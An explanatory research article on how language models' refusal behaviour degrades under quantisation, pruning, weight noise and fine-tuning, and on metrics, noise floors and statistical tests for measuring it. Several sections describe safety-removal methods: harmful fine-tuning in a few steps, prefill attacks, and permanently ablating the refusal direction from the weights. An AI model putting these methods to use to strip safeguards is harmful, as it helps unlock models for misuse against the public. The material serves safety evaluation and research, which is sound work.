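# How Language Models Lose Safety Behaviour When Their Weights Change: Gradual and Sudden Degradation

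## What can change in a trained model, and what gradual and sudden loss mean

Chat models such as Llama and Qwen learn late in training to refuse requests that their developers consider harmful. Refusal depends on the model's weights, the numbers that also encode its other abilities, and these often change after the developer has finished testing. Suppose a company tests a model at full precision, finds that it refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, and publishes it. One user downloads a copy in which a third party has rounded every weight to 4 bits so that the model fits on a laptop. Another user trains the published model further on her firm's customer-service logs. Both users now run models whose weights differ from those the company tested, so their models may not refuse the same 98 requests.

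The first user's situation is typical. Most chat models on phones and laptops are 4-bit copies, and the people who make them usually test capability but assume without testing that refusal still works, as Kaya writes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026).

### Weights, and where refusal comes from

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats. To compute the probabilities, the model passes lists of numbers through dozens of layers, which multiply them by matrices. These lists are called activations, and they depend on the prompt. The entries of the matrices are the weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 7 billion weights.

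Training sets a model's weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on some text, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. A very long first round on ordinary text produces a base model, which answers harmful requests much as it answers any others. Safety training comes afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies harmful requests paired with refusals and trains the model to make those refusals more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own replies, and a scoring model trained on human preferences rewards the better ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, and raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer.

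Safety training further adjusts the model's weights, without writing any explicit rules into it, and can be very effective. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of Gemma-7B. The base model produced harmful output in 85.4% of cases, and the chat version in 2.1%.

### Four ways to change a weight matrix

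Take a matrix with only nine weights. The table shows it in its original state and after four kinds of change.

| Version | First row | Second row | Third row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 | −0.2, 0.7, −0.6 | 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 |
| Quantised to 2 bits | 0.9, −0.6, −0.1 | −0.1, 0.9, −0.6 | 0.4, −0.1, 0.4 |
| Pruned | 0.9, −0.4, 0 | 0, 0.7, −0.6 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| With random noise | 0.8, −0.3, 0.3 | −0.1, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.2, −0.2, 0.6 |
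| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 1.1, −0.4, 0 | −0.4, 0.7, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.1, 0.4 |

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Two bits allow four values, here −0.6, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and each weight is rounded to the nearest one. Real 4-bit formats allow sixteen values, and in the default format that Kaya tested, every group of 64 weights has its own sixteen. The rounding error is the difference between the rounded matrix and the original.

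Pruning sets weights to zero. The example removes the four smallest weights, which is called magnitude pruning. A more careful method, Wanda, also takes the inputs into account. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) describes Wanda as multiplying the magnitude of each weight by the typical size of its input, then removing the weights with the lowest products. If the first input were typically twice as large as the third, the 0.3 in the bottom row would rank above the 0.5 at the end of that row. Other pruning methods remove whole layers.

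Weight noise adds a random number to every weight. Faulty hardware can have a similar effect, but usually researchers add the noise deliberately to learn how a random change of a given size affects the model.

Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on new data. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. At a glance, the result would look like the noise row, but the gradient determines each change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to W to give W + BA. In the example, B is the column (1, −1, 1) and A is the row (0.2, 0, −0.1), so LoRA trains six numbers instead of nine. The saving is greater for larger matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 8 (eight columns in B, eight rows in A) trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

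All four changes in the table have the same size, measured as the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences from the original. That size is 0.39, about 26% of the length of the original matrix. But the changes affect the output differently. On the input (2, 0, −1), the LoRA change moves the output by 0.87 and the rounding moves it by 0.41. On the input (0, 1, 0), the LoRA change has no effect. Only fine-tuning follows a gradient towards particular replies, so it can teach compliance, while the other three can only do damage.

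### Three shapes of loss

Now put the size of the change on the horizontal axis of a graph and some measure of safety on the vertical one, say the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The curve can fall in several ways. These are invented percentages for three of them:

| Size of change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 98 | 84 | 70 | 56 | 42 | 28 | 14 |
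| Threshold-like | 98 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 70 | 44 | 18 |
| Abrupt | 98 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 12 | 9 | 8 |

A graded loss of safety behaviour is roughly proportional to the size of the change to the model. In a threshold-like loss, the behaviour stays about the same until the change reaches a certain size, then declines steadily. An abrupt loss starts the same way, but once the decline begins, most of it happens within a small further increase in the size of the change.

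Whether the loss is gradual or sudden determines what testing can detect. A developer who tests at sizes 0, 3 and 6 will notice a gradual loss at size 3, while more than half of the refusals remain. If the loss is sudden, the test at size 3 shows no problem, and the developer releases a copy at size 4 with almost no refusals left. Rounding and pruning usually happen in one step, with no intermediate stages to test, but the shape of the loss still determines whether a good result at 8 bits helps predict the result at 4 bits.

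Real examples are less tidy than the table. The clearest graded curve comes from Kaya, who took the 4-bit rounding error of Qwen2.5-3B and added it back to the original weights at half, full and double strength, and also with its sign reversed. With the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written for it, the model carried on into harmful content more often as the error grew, nearly in a straight line, by 4.6 percentage points per unit of error. A curve like that has no harmless size of change, only smaller and larger harms. (Random noise tends to behave differently, since around many models there is a "safety basin" within which it hardly alters average safety.)

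In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) changed activations rather than weights. They suppressed refusal with a direction vector, then kept only the largest coordinates of that vector. The effect weakened slowly at first and dropped sharply only once the remaining coordinates carried less than about half of the vector's squared length. Half was also the lowest setting they tested, so the drop could have been gradual or sudden, a common ambiguity when measurements are sparse.

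Safety behaviour can also degrade within a few training steps. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing, rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Anyone who tested only every six steps would see one abrupt jump, but the rate had already risen by the second step. These figures track the number of steps, not how far the weights moved, so a loss that is sudden in training time can still be fairly gradual relative to the size of the weight change.

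### Refusal in the first few tokens

Six steps are enough partly because the first few words of a reply determine whether it will be a refusal. On the 330 harmful instructions used by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had no safety training, but it could already complete a refusal because doing so only requires continuing ordinary English.

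Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing the probabilities of a reply's first few words, and current training seems to work this way. When the same team fed identical harmful answers to aligned and base models and compared their next-token probabilities, the two differed strongly over the first few tokens and only slightly afterwards. As a result, if an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the aligned model (a "prefill"), the attack success rate climbs quickly from near zero to over 50% as the opening gets longer. The team calls this shallow safety alignment and traces it to the training data. People do not write examples in which a reply begins to help with a crime and then refuses, and in RLHF a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

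Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an argument about gradients. They prove that if, after some point in a reply, the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how fast the model's raw scores can change. As ε shrinks, later tokens contribute almost nothing to the training signal, which concentrates on the opening. This seems right as a tendency, and they claim only a soft version of it. But the theorem is weak when applied to real models, because the probabilities they measured in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B settle at around 0.5, and at ε = 0.5 the bound no longer excludes anything.

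Newer models mostly show the same pattern. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that a harmful prefill of 25 tokens cut refusal from about 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply and read the activations there. A linear classifier could use these activations to tell harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. So even when refusal is shallow, the model still carries information about harmfulness deep into the reply, though this doesn't lead it to refuse during ordinary generation.

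Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, need a larger correction. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four and showed that the chain of thought affects whether the model refuses. For some prompts to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the chain of thought was enough to determine this. In one case, the model refused every time its reasoning began with "someone is asking me" how to commit identity theft, but nearly always complied when it began with "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

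Shallowness also depends on how a model is trained. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before it answers, and the difference from the unaligned model then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the evidence for shallow alignment as consistent with the idea in selected models and settings, but not as proof that safety is merely a filter added at the end.

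### The refusal direction

The second finding, from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), concerns activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer and each template token between the instruction and the reply, they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They kept the resulting vector, r, that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for three benefits of yoga, and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

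Replacing every activation x with x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, removes the part of x that points along r̂. Replacing each matrix W that writes into the model's running activations with W − r̂r̂ᵀW has the same effect and makes the change permanent. If the refusal direction in the nine-weight example were the second output, this edit would set the middle row to zero. The edit requires no training and no examples of harmful answers. On a standard set of harmful requests, it raised the attack success rate of Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. The largest model of each family stayed within 1.4 points of its original score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. For the edited Llama-2 7B, the attack success rate was 79.9% without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with it.

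The paper presents this as proof that such a direction exists and leaves open what it means. Later work has mostly questioned whether there is only one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched by gradient descent instead of averaging and found several directions that control refusal independently. It also found whole cones of directions, in which every mixture of a few basis vectors controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Many of these directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportion. Removing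 the safety direction still left a refusal rate of roughly 30 to 50% on vague or impossible requests, in a test built so that the unaltered model refuses only half of the prompts it should. For harmful requests, then, "one direction" is still a good working description of what an intervention can do, but a poorer description of how the model represents refusal.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in reasoning models, removing the direction increased compliance less reliably than in other models and typically lowered performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%.

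The refusal direction is also separate from the model's representation of harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three chat models and found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token before the reply cluster by whether the model will refuse. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal.

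Compression also seems to preserve the refusal mechanism, at least in the two Llama models that Chhabra and Khalili examined. A single direction still controlled refusal after every kind of pruning and quantisation they analysed. The most effective direction came from the same layer and token position as before in all the quantised versions, but from a different layer or token position in four of the five pruned versions.

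## How the loss of safety is measured, and how the measure shapes the curve

Each point on a curve of lost safety reduces a few hundred replies to one number, and different scoring methods can give very different numbers for the same model. Suppose a heavily damaged model receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 40 of them, 10 in unusual wording, gives harmful answers to 20, and replies to the other 40 with gibberish. A program that searches for stock refusal phrases finds only 30 refusals and counts the other 70 replies as successful attacks, for an attack success rate of 70%. A person who checks each reply for harmful help reports 20%. The 70% figure makes the model look more dangerous than it is, and neither figure shows that many of its replies are gibberish.

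### Keywords, judges and people

Searching for stock refusal phrases is the method that takes the least computation. A program checks each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This can work well on an unaltered model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, which begins nearly all its replies to harmful requests with one of those two phrases.

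Keyword matching becomes less reliable when the weights change, because fine-tuning alters a model's style and the model may go on refusing in words that aren't on the list. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, avoided keyword matching for this reason. They warn that it undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models by an amount that depends on the style, and therefore on the model, though they give no figure for the error. This undercount makes fine-tuning look more harmful than it is. Keyword matching can also make the opposite error, counting a reply as a refusal when it opens with an apology and then helps. If the researcher has prefilled the start of the reply, keyword matching is useless, as Kaya points out, because the prefill takes the place where the refusal phrases would appear.

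The usual alternative is to have a second language model, called a judge, read the request and the reply and pick a label. Judges handle unusual wording better, but their accuracy varies with the type of reply. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, used a judge called WildGuard, whose labels agreed well with human labels, with a kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kaya's judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached a kappa of only 0.50 to 0.60 on prefilled replies.

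Much of that disagreement came from replies that were cut short. Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and many of Qwen2.5-3B's replies opened with something like a refusal and hit the limit at about the point where they began to comply. The judge tended to classify a reply as harmful only if the harmful content appeared in it, while the human labels also counted replies that had clearly started to deliver that content. As a result, 21.1% of this model's replies were harmful according to the judge and 38.3% according to the human labels. The measured 4-bit effect in Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 percentage points under this judge, 11.0 under a second judge, and 19.4 under the human labels. The effect has the same direction under all three measures, but the slope of the curve is very different.

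Human labels are imperfect too. Kaya labelled all 800 replies alone, and the 95% interval for the 19.4 figure runs from 6.0 to 33.4. Few studies have the resources to label replies by hand at every perturbation size, so most points on a curve normally come from an automated judge.

A judge needs a separate label for incoherent text, as Kaya's judge had. Otherwise it must label gibberish as "refused" or "complied", and that choice affects the curve most at the damaged end, where the drop is expected. Models can also fail in stranger ways. In one 4-bit format, Qwen2.5-3B failed to end its turn and made up the user's next message in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts.

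Measuring refusals only on harmful prompts also can't show whether a model has become worse at recognising harmful prompts or more likely to answer prompts of any kind, so researchers need to test harmless prompts too. Heimann and Jacob fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 school maths problems. Its refusal rate fell from 95.5% to 81.0% on harmful prompts and from 19.8% to 7.3% on harmless ones, many of them chosen to look alarming. The gap between the two rates went from 75.7 percentage points to 73.7. By that measure, the model could still separate the two kinds of prompt almost as well as before, and most of the lost refusals reflect a general shift towards answering.

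Heavy damage can make a model refuse more safe prompts and also answer more unsafe ones. When Xu and colleagues stored a Yi model's intermediate results at 2 bits, it refused 85.2% of safe prompts, up from 2.0%, and answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. A researcher who tested only one kind of prompt would see the model as either overcautious or compliant.

### Counting the prompts that change

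The attack success rate describes one model at a time. Other measures compare the original and the altered model prompt by prompt. Xu and colleagues use a measure they call ConditionalFlip:

ConditionalFlip = (prompts that the original refuses and the altered model answers) ÷ (prompts that the original refuses)

ConditionalFlip has an advantage over the raw attack success rate because it excludes prompts that the original model already answered. But it counts only changes from refusing to answering. Suppose the original model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts, and the altered model answers 8 of those 80 but refuses 8 of the other 20. The attack success rate is 20% before and after. ConditionalFlip is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Churn, which counts changes in both directions, is 16 out of 100, or 16%.

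All three numbers are correct, but ConditionalFlip can never be negative, so any change that shuffles outcomes at random will raise it, even if the altered model complies no more often overall. A small positive value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many refusals a harmless change would flip.

Churn has a longer history outside safety, where engineers used the word for predictions that change when a company replaces one model with another. Dutta and colleagues (2024) showed that compressed language models can keep their accuracy while changing many individual answers. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found an extreme case in a reward model, which scores replies during RLHF. They had it score 2,985 pairs of replies and counted the higher-scoring reply in each pair as its choice. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits changed 119 choices, 60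 for the worse and 59 for the better, so its accuracy only moved from 88.41% to 88.38%.

Balanced churn in refusals leaves the overall risk about the same but changes which dangerous requests the model answers. This matters if a developer has tested particular dangerous requests and fixed the failures, because the altered copy may answer some of those requests.

Churn also depends heavily on the prompts, so a figure from one set is a poor guide to churn on another. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a 421-million-parameter model that picks one of several options. Rounding it to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on the kinds of question it was trained for and 21.4% on unfamiliar ones.

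### Margins, and how a steady change becomes a jump

Every measure so far waits for an outcome to change. A margin can register movement before that. For a given prompt, one can define it as

m = log P(refusing opening) − log P(compliant opening),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each opening. If a model gives "I cannot" a probability of 0.90 and "Sure" 0.05, the margin is log 18, or about 2.9. If an altered copy gives them 0.60 and 0.30, the margin is log 2, or about 0.7. When the model always picks the more probable opening, both copies refuse, and no count of refusals will show a difference. The second copy is nevertheless much closer to complying.

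Khan and Tiwari found something similar when they deleted six layers from their small model. A count of changed decisions would have shown almost no damage, because only 0.9% changed on familiar questions, but the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 39.2%.

Margins can also mislead, because they cover only the openings that the researcher chose, and a model may open with a refusal and then help, as Qwen2.5-3B often did in Kaya's prefilled tests. They differ from perplexity, the standard measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity averages over everything the model might say, so refusal can deteriorate while perplexity hardly changes. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

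Margins are most useful here for showing how a smooth change inside a model can look sudden from outside. Suppose a model's refusal margins over a large set of harmful prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 4, and a perturbation lowers every margin by the same amount. The model refuses only the prompts whose margins are above zero. The table gives the refusal rates for two such models, whose margins have standard deviations of 0.5 and 3.

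| Margins lowered by | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Refusal rate, standard deviation 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| Refusal rate, standard deviation 3 | 91% | 84% | 75% | 63% | 50% | 37% | 25% |

The mean margin falls linearly in both models. But as the perturbation grows from 3 to 5, refusal falls abruptly in the first model, from 98% to 2%, and more gradually in the second, from 63% to 37%, even though the perturbation lowers every margin by the same amount.

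In general, if the margins have mean μ and standard deviation s, lowering them by d leaves a refusal rate of Φ((μ − d)/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The curve is steepest at d = μ, where the refusal rate falls by about 0.4/s per unit of d, which is 80 percentage points for the first model and 13 for the second. The steepness therefore depends on how much the prompts differ from one another, as well as on the model.

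If a benchmark contains only blatant requests of a similar kind, the model probably refuses them all by similar margins, so it will seem to fail all at once. If the benchmark also includes borderline requests, the same model may seem to fail gradually. Two studies can therefore report curves of different shapes even when the model has changed internally in the same way.

### The earlier dispute about sudden abilities

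A similar argument arose a few years ago about what models can do. Researchers had called abilities such as multi-digit arithmetic "emergent" because small models scored near zero on them and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the metric. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰, which is 11% at p = 0.80, 35% at p = 0.90 and 90% at p = 0.99. Steady improvement in per-token accuracy therefore looks like a jump under a metric that gives credit only for a perfect answer.

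Refusal involves a cut-off at zero rather than a product of ten probabilities, but the effect is much the same. The replies to Schaeffer and colleagues also apply to refusal.

Jason Wei soon replied that the all-or-nothing metric is often the one people care about, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong. This applies to refusal too. In the first row of refusal rates above, a user who lowers the margins by 5 gets a model that answers almost every harmful request. That collapse is real, but the margins show that it approached steadily and that someone could have predicted it.

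Another reply was that some jumps persist under smooth metrics. Du and colleagues (2024) plotted task performance against the loss that models reached in pretraining. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even with a continuous metric. Safety behaviour could work the same way, because margins need not fall in a straight line as a perturbation grows. Plotting the margin next to the refusal rate would test this. A sudden drop in the refusal rate comes from the cut-off if the margin falls steadily, and from an abrupt change inside the model if the margin drops suddenly too.

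### A noise model of flips

The worked example lowered every margin by the same amount. Undirected damage such as rounding might instead push each margin up or down at random. Shewale and colleagues wrote this down for reward models, where the margin m is the difference between the scores of two replies. After rounding, the margin becomes m + ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The choice flips when ε is larger than m and has the opposite sign, so

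P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ).

With σ = 1, a choice with a margin of 2 flips 2.3% of the time and one with a margin of 0.5 flips 31% of the time. The only parameter is σ, and researchers can measure it without fitting it to the flips by scoring the same replies with both models and taking the standard deviation of the differences.

The team tested this on eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with several 4-bit methods. It gets the broad pattern right, since at least 88.9% of the flips in each of the 30 combinations occurred where the original margin was smaller than 2σ. It also helps explain why small models are more fragile. Within the Qwen3 family, under one 4-bit format, the noise was 0.34 times the spread of the margins at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.10 times at 8 billion, while the flip rate fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

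The predicted rates are less accurate. The model predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations, sometimes nearly twice as many as observed (7.3% against 3.8% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama). For chat models that judge pairs of replies in words, it sometimes predicted too few. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted 23.6% against an observed 37.6%, because choices flipped even when their margins were 3 to 5 times σ, which normally distributed noise would almost never cause.

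Measuring churn on 200 problems and assuming the rest would behave alike predicted the overall flip rate better than the noise model did, with a typical error of 1.0 percentage point rather than 2.4. The margin is still the best guide to which choices will flip. A randomly chosen flipped pair has a smaller original margin than a randomly chosen unflipped pair about 93% of the time.

Reward models don't refuse anything, so it is unclear how far this result applies to refusals. The most direct test seems to be one by Razan and Shivam (2026), summarised by Kaya, which compared random weight noise with real 4-bit quantization error by measuring refusal margins at the first token. The refusals with the smallest margins in the original model were the ones lost, as the noise model implies, but the noise model predicted fewer flips than occurred. Anyone relying on it to approve a compressed model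 would therefore underestimate the loss of safety.

Some researchers think that rounding mainly shrinks margins. According to *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026), Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) fitted such a shrinkage to 16 models and predicted their flip rates with a median error of 1.0 point. Shrinking a margin can't change its sign, so it causes no flips by itself, but it makes flips from noise more likely. Khan and Tiwari found a constant offset instead of shrinkage in their small model. A straight-line fit of new margins to old ones predicted its flip rates to within 1.1 points for rounding, but missed by up to 9.0 points when they deleted layers, narrowed them or set weights to zero. So the margin models work best for rounding, and there is little reason yet to trust them for pruning.

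The noise model also limits how far the refusal curve can fall. The probability that noise flips a decision, Φ(−|m|/σ), never exceeds one half, so noise with mean zero can't make a model that refuses comply more often than not. Adding such noise to the margins of the first model in the worked example (mean 4, standard deviation 0.5), instead of lowering them, gives a refusal rate of Φ(4/√(0.25 + σ²)). This is 84% at σ = 4 and 69% at σ = 8, and it slowly approaches 50% as σ grows.

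Symmetric noise would flip at most half of a model's refusals, however small their margins, so a collapse to near-zero refusal requires most margins to shift in the same direction. Xu and colleagues report one of the sharpest drops in the literature, in Gemma-2-9B. With the model's stored activations at 3 bits, 0.8% of its refusals flipped, and at 2 bits 91.8% did. They attribute the jump to narrow refusal margins, but those alone wouldn't be enough. Either the rounding pushed nearly all the margins in the same direction, or the model broke down in a way that the judge counted as compliance. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because Gemma's perplexity also got much worse at 2 bits.

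### What the horizontal axis hides

Gemma's jump occurred "within one bit", but bits are a misleading unit because each bit removed makes the rounding step more than twice as wide, if the range stays the same. A number stored in b bits can take 2ᵇ values, with 2ᵇ − 1 intervals between the lowest and the highest, so going from 4 to 3 to 2 bits leaves 15, 7 and 3 intervals. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical model that loses exactly 5 percentage points of refusal for every unit of rounding step, where one unit is the step at 4 bits.

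| Bits | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 255 | 63 | 31 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounding step (4 bits = 1) | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Refusal lost, in points | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5 | 11 | 25 |

This loss is a straight line when plotted against the rounding step, but when plotted against bits it looks flat at first and then changes sharply. A model with a real threshold will look even more abrupt when plotted against bits.

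Measuring only at whole numbers of bits also leaves large gaps in the data. The rounding step grows by a factor of 2.3 from 3 bits to 2, with no ordinary format in between. Results at 3 and 2 bits alone therefore can't establish that a loss is abrupt.

Formats with the same number of bits can produce errors of different sizes, because they differ in where they place the permitted values and in how many weights share a scale. In Kaya's experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, the default 4-bit format typically changed a weight matrix by 9.4% of its length, and another 4-bit format, MXFP4, changed it by 11.8%. The length of the error relative to the weights is therefore a better horizontal axis than the number of bits. Researchers can fill the gaps on that axis by scaling a real rounding error up and down, as Kaya did.

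### The noise floor

Judging whether a different outcome on 10% of prompts is a large change for an altered model requires a baseline. Kaya first generated replies twice from the same weights, always choosing the most probable token, which should produce no differences. The text was identical for two models. Kaya then tested 8-bit copies of three models, whose average likelihood on harmless replies was almost unchanged. Each reply started from an eight-token compliant prefill.

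| 8-bit copy of | Replies identical to the original's | Judged labels that changed | Change in rate of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 points |

None of the changes in the rate is statistically significant. Up to a tenth of the labels changed, but in about equal numbers in each direction. Kaya attributes this to many prefilled replies being borderline between complying and refusing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model picks, and this changes the rest of the reply.

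If that is right, the floor should be much lower when refusals are firm. Xu and colleagues' work offers some support: without any prefill, storing a Qwen model's activations at 8 bits flipped only 0.2% of its refusals. The comparison is loose because the model was larger and the rounding was of a different kind. Still, it suggests that each study needs to measure its own floor, since 10% churn could be noise in one setting and a serious failure in another.

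Random sampling adds further noise to the measurement. When Kaya sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, as deployed chatbots usually do, two runs of the unaltered Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%.

Software can also change outcomes. Blagojevich and Sunderland gave 2,400 questions to two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that choose answers from a fixed list. They compared rounding with several things users don't normally think of as changes to a model.

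| What changed | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing except a restart of the server | 0 to 0.92% |
| The software that runs the model | 0.25 to 0.67% |
| The number of requests handled together | 0.33 to 0.62% |
| The low-level code for one type of layer | 0.42 to 0.58% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.88 to 2.12% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 3.50 to 5.79% |

Every effect of 4-bit compression was clearly larger than every effect of the software. A few of the differences at 8 bits were too small to be sure of. Restarting the two serving programs changed the results of only one, and the other gave identical results every time. These models make quick choices and don't write long replies, so the percentages probably don't transfer to refusal. But the same sources of noise will be present in any comparison that uses different software for the original and the compressed copy.

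To find a real change in the rate against this background, a researcher should give both models the same prompts and compare their responses prompt by prompt. Suppose that out of 500 harmful prompts the original answers 50 and the altered copy answers 70. If the researcher treats these as two separate samples, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two models disagree, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If 30 prompts flipped towards compliance and 10 towards refusal, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. With more churn, such as 60 flips towards compliance and 40 towards refusal, the rate would still rise by 4 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven nearly 6% of the time.

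A paired test can show that the refusal rate changed, but not why. To investigate the cause, the researcher needs a null comparison, which is a copy that goes through the same conversion, software and judge but whose weights have barely moved. An 8-bit copy works well. If its refusal rate shifts as much as the 4-bit copy's, the extra rounding is probably not the cause. If only the 4-bit copy's rate shifts, the restart, the software and the judge become much less likely explanations. Even then, any perturbation of that size might have had the same effect.

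## Random noise added to the weights

Random noise is the simplest perturbation to study, because researchers can make it any size and it isn't aimed at any particular behaviour. The idea of a safety basin comes from such an experiment. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added noise to four open chat models and reported that refusal stayed almost intact until the noise reached a certain size, then collapsed.

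### Mapping the weights around a model

The experiment starts with a chat model's weights, θ. For every weight, the team draws a random number from a normal distribution, and together these numbers form a direction, d. Some layers have much larger weights than others, so the team rescales the part of d that belongs to each layer i until it is as long as that layer's own weights:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖,

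where ‖ ‖ stands for length. They then add a multiple α of the rescaled direction to the weights, give the altered model the first 80 harmful instructions from a standard set called AdvBench, and record its attack success rate S. This gives one point on the curve

f(α) = S(θ + αd̂).

They repeat the test in 20 steps between α = −0.5 and α = 0.5. Because of the rescaling, α is the size of the change relative to the weights, so at α = 0.1 every layer has moved by 10% of its length. The noise row in the nine-weight example corresponds to α = 0.26. The default 4-bit rounding error that Kaya measured in Qwen2.5-3B is about as large as noise at α = 0.09.

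The four models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which was fine-tuned from Llama 2's base model. In each of them, the attack success rate stayed close to its original level around α = 0 and then rose sharply, a pattern Peng and colleagues compare to a step function. The flat region varied in width and depth between models, and it was wider in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in the 7-billion version. The shape was similar when the team moved along two random directions at once, used a different set of harmful prompts, or scored the responses with a judge model, Llama Guard 2.

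The flat region may arise partly because refusal depends mainly on a few directions in weight space, and random noise barely moves the weights along any one of them. The typical cosine similarity between two random directions in n dimensions is √(2/(πn)), or about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. Even at α = 0.5, noise therefore typically moves the weights along a given direction by only about five millionths of the weight vector's length. Fine-tuning can move them much further along the directions that affect refusal, with a much smaller total change.

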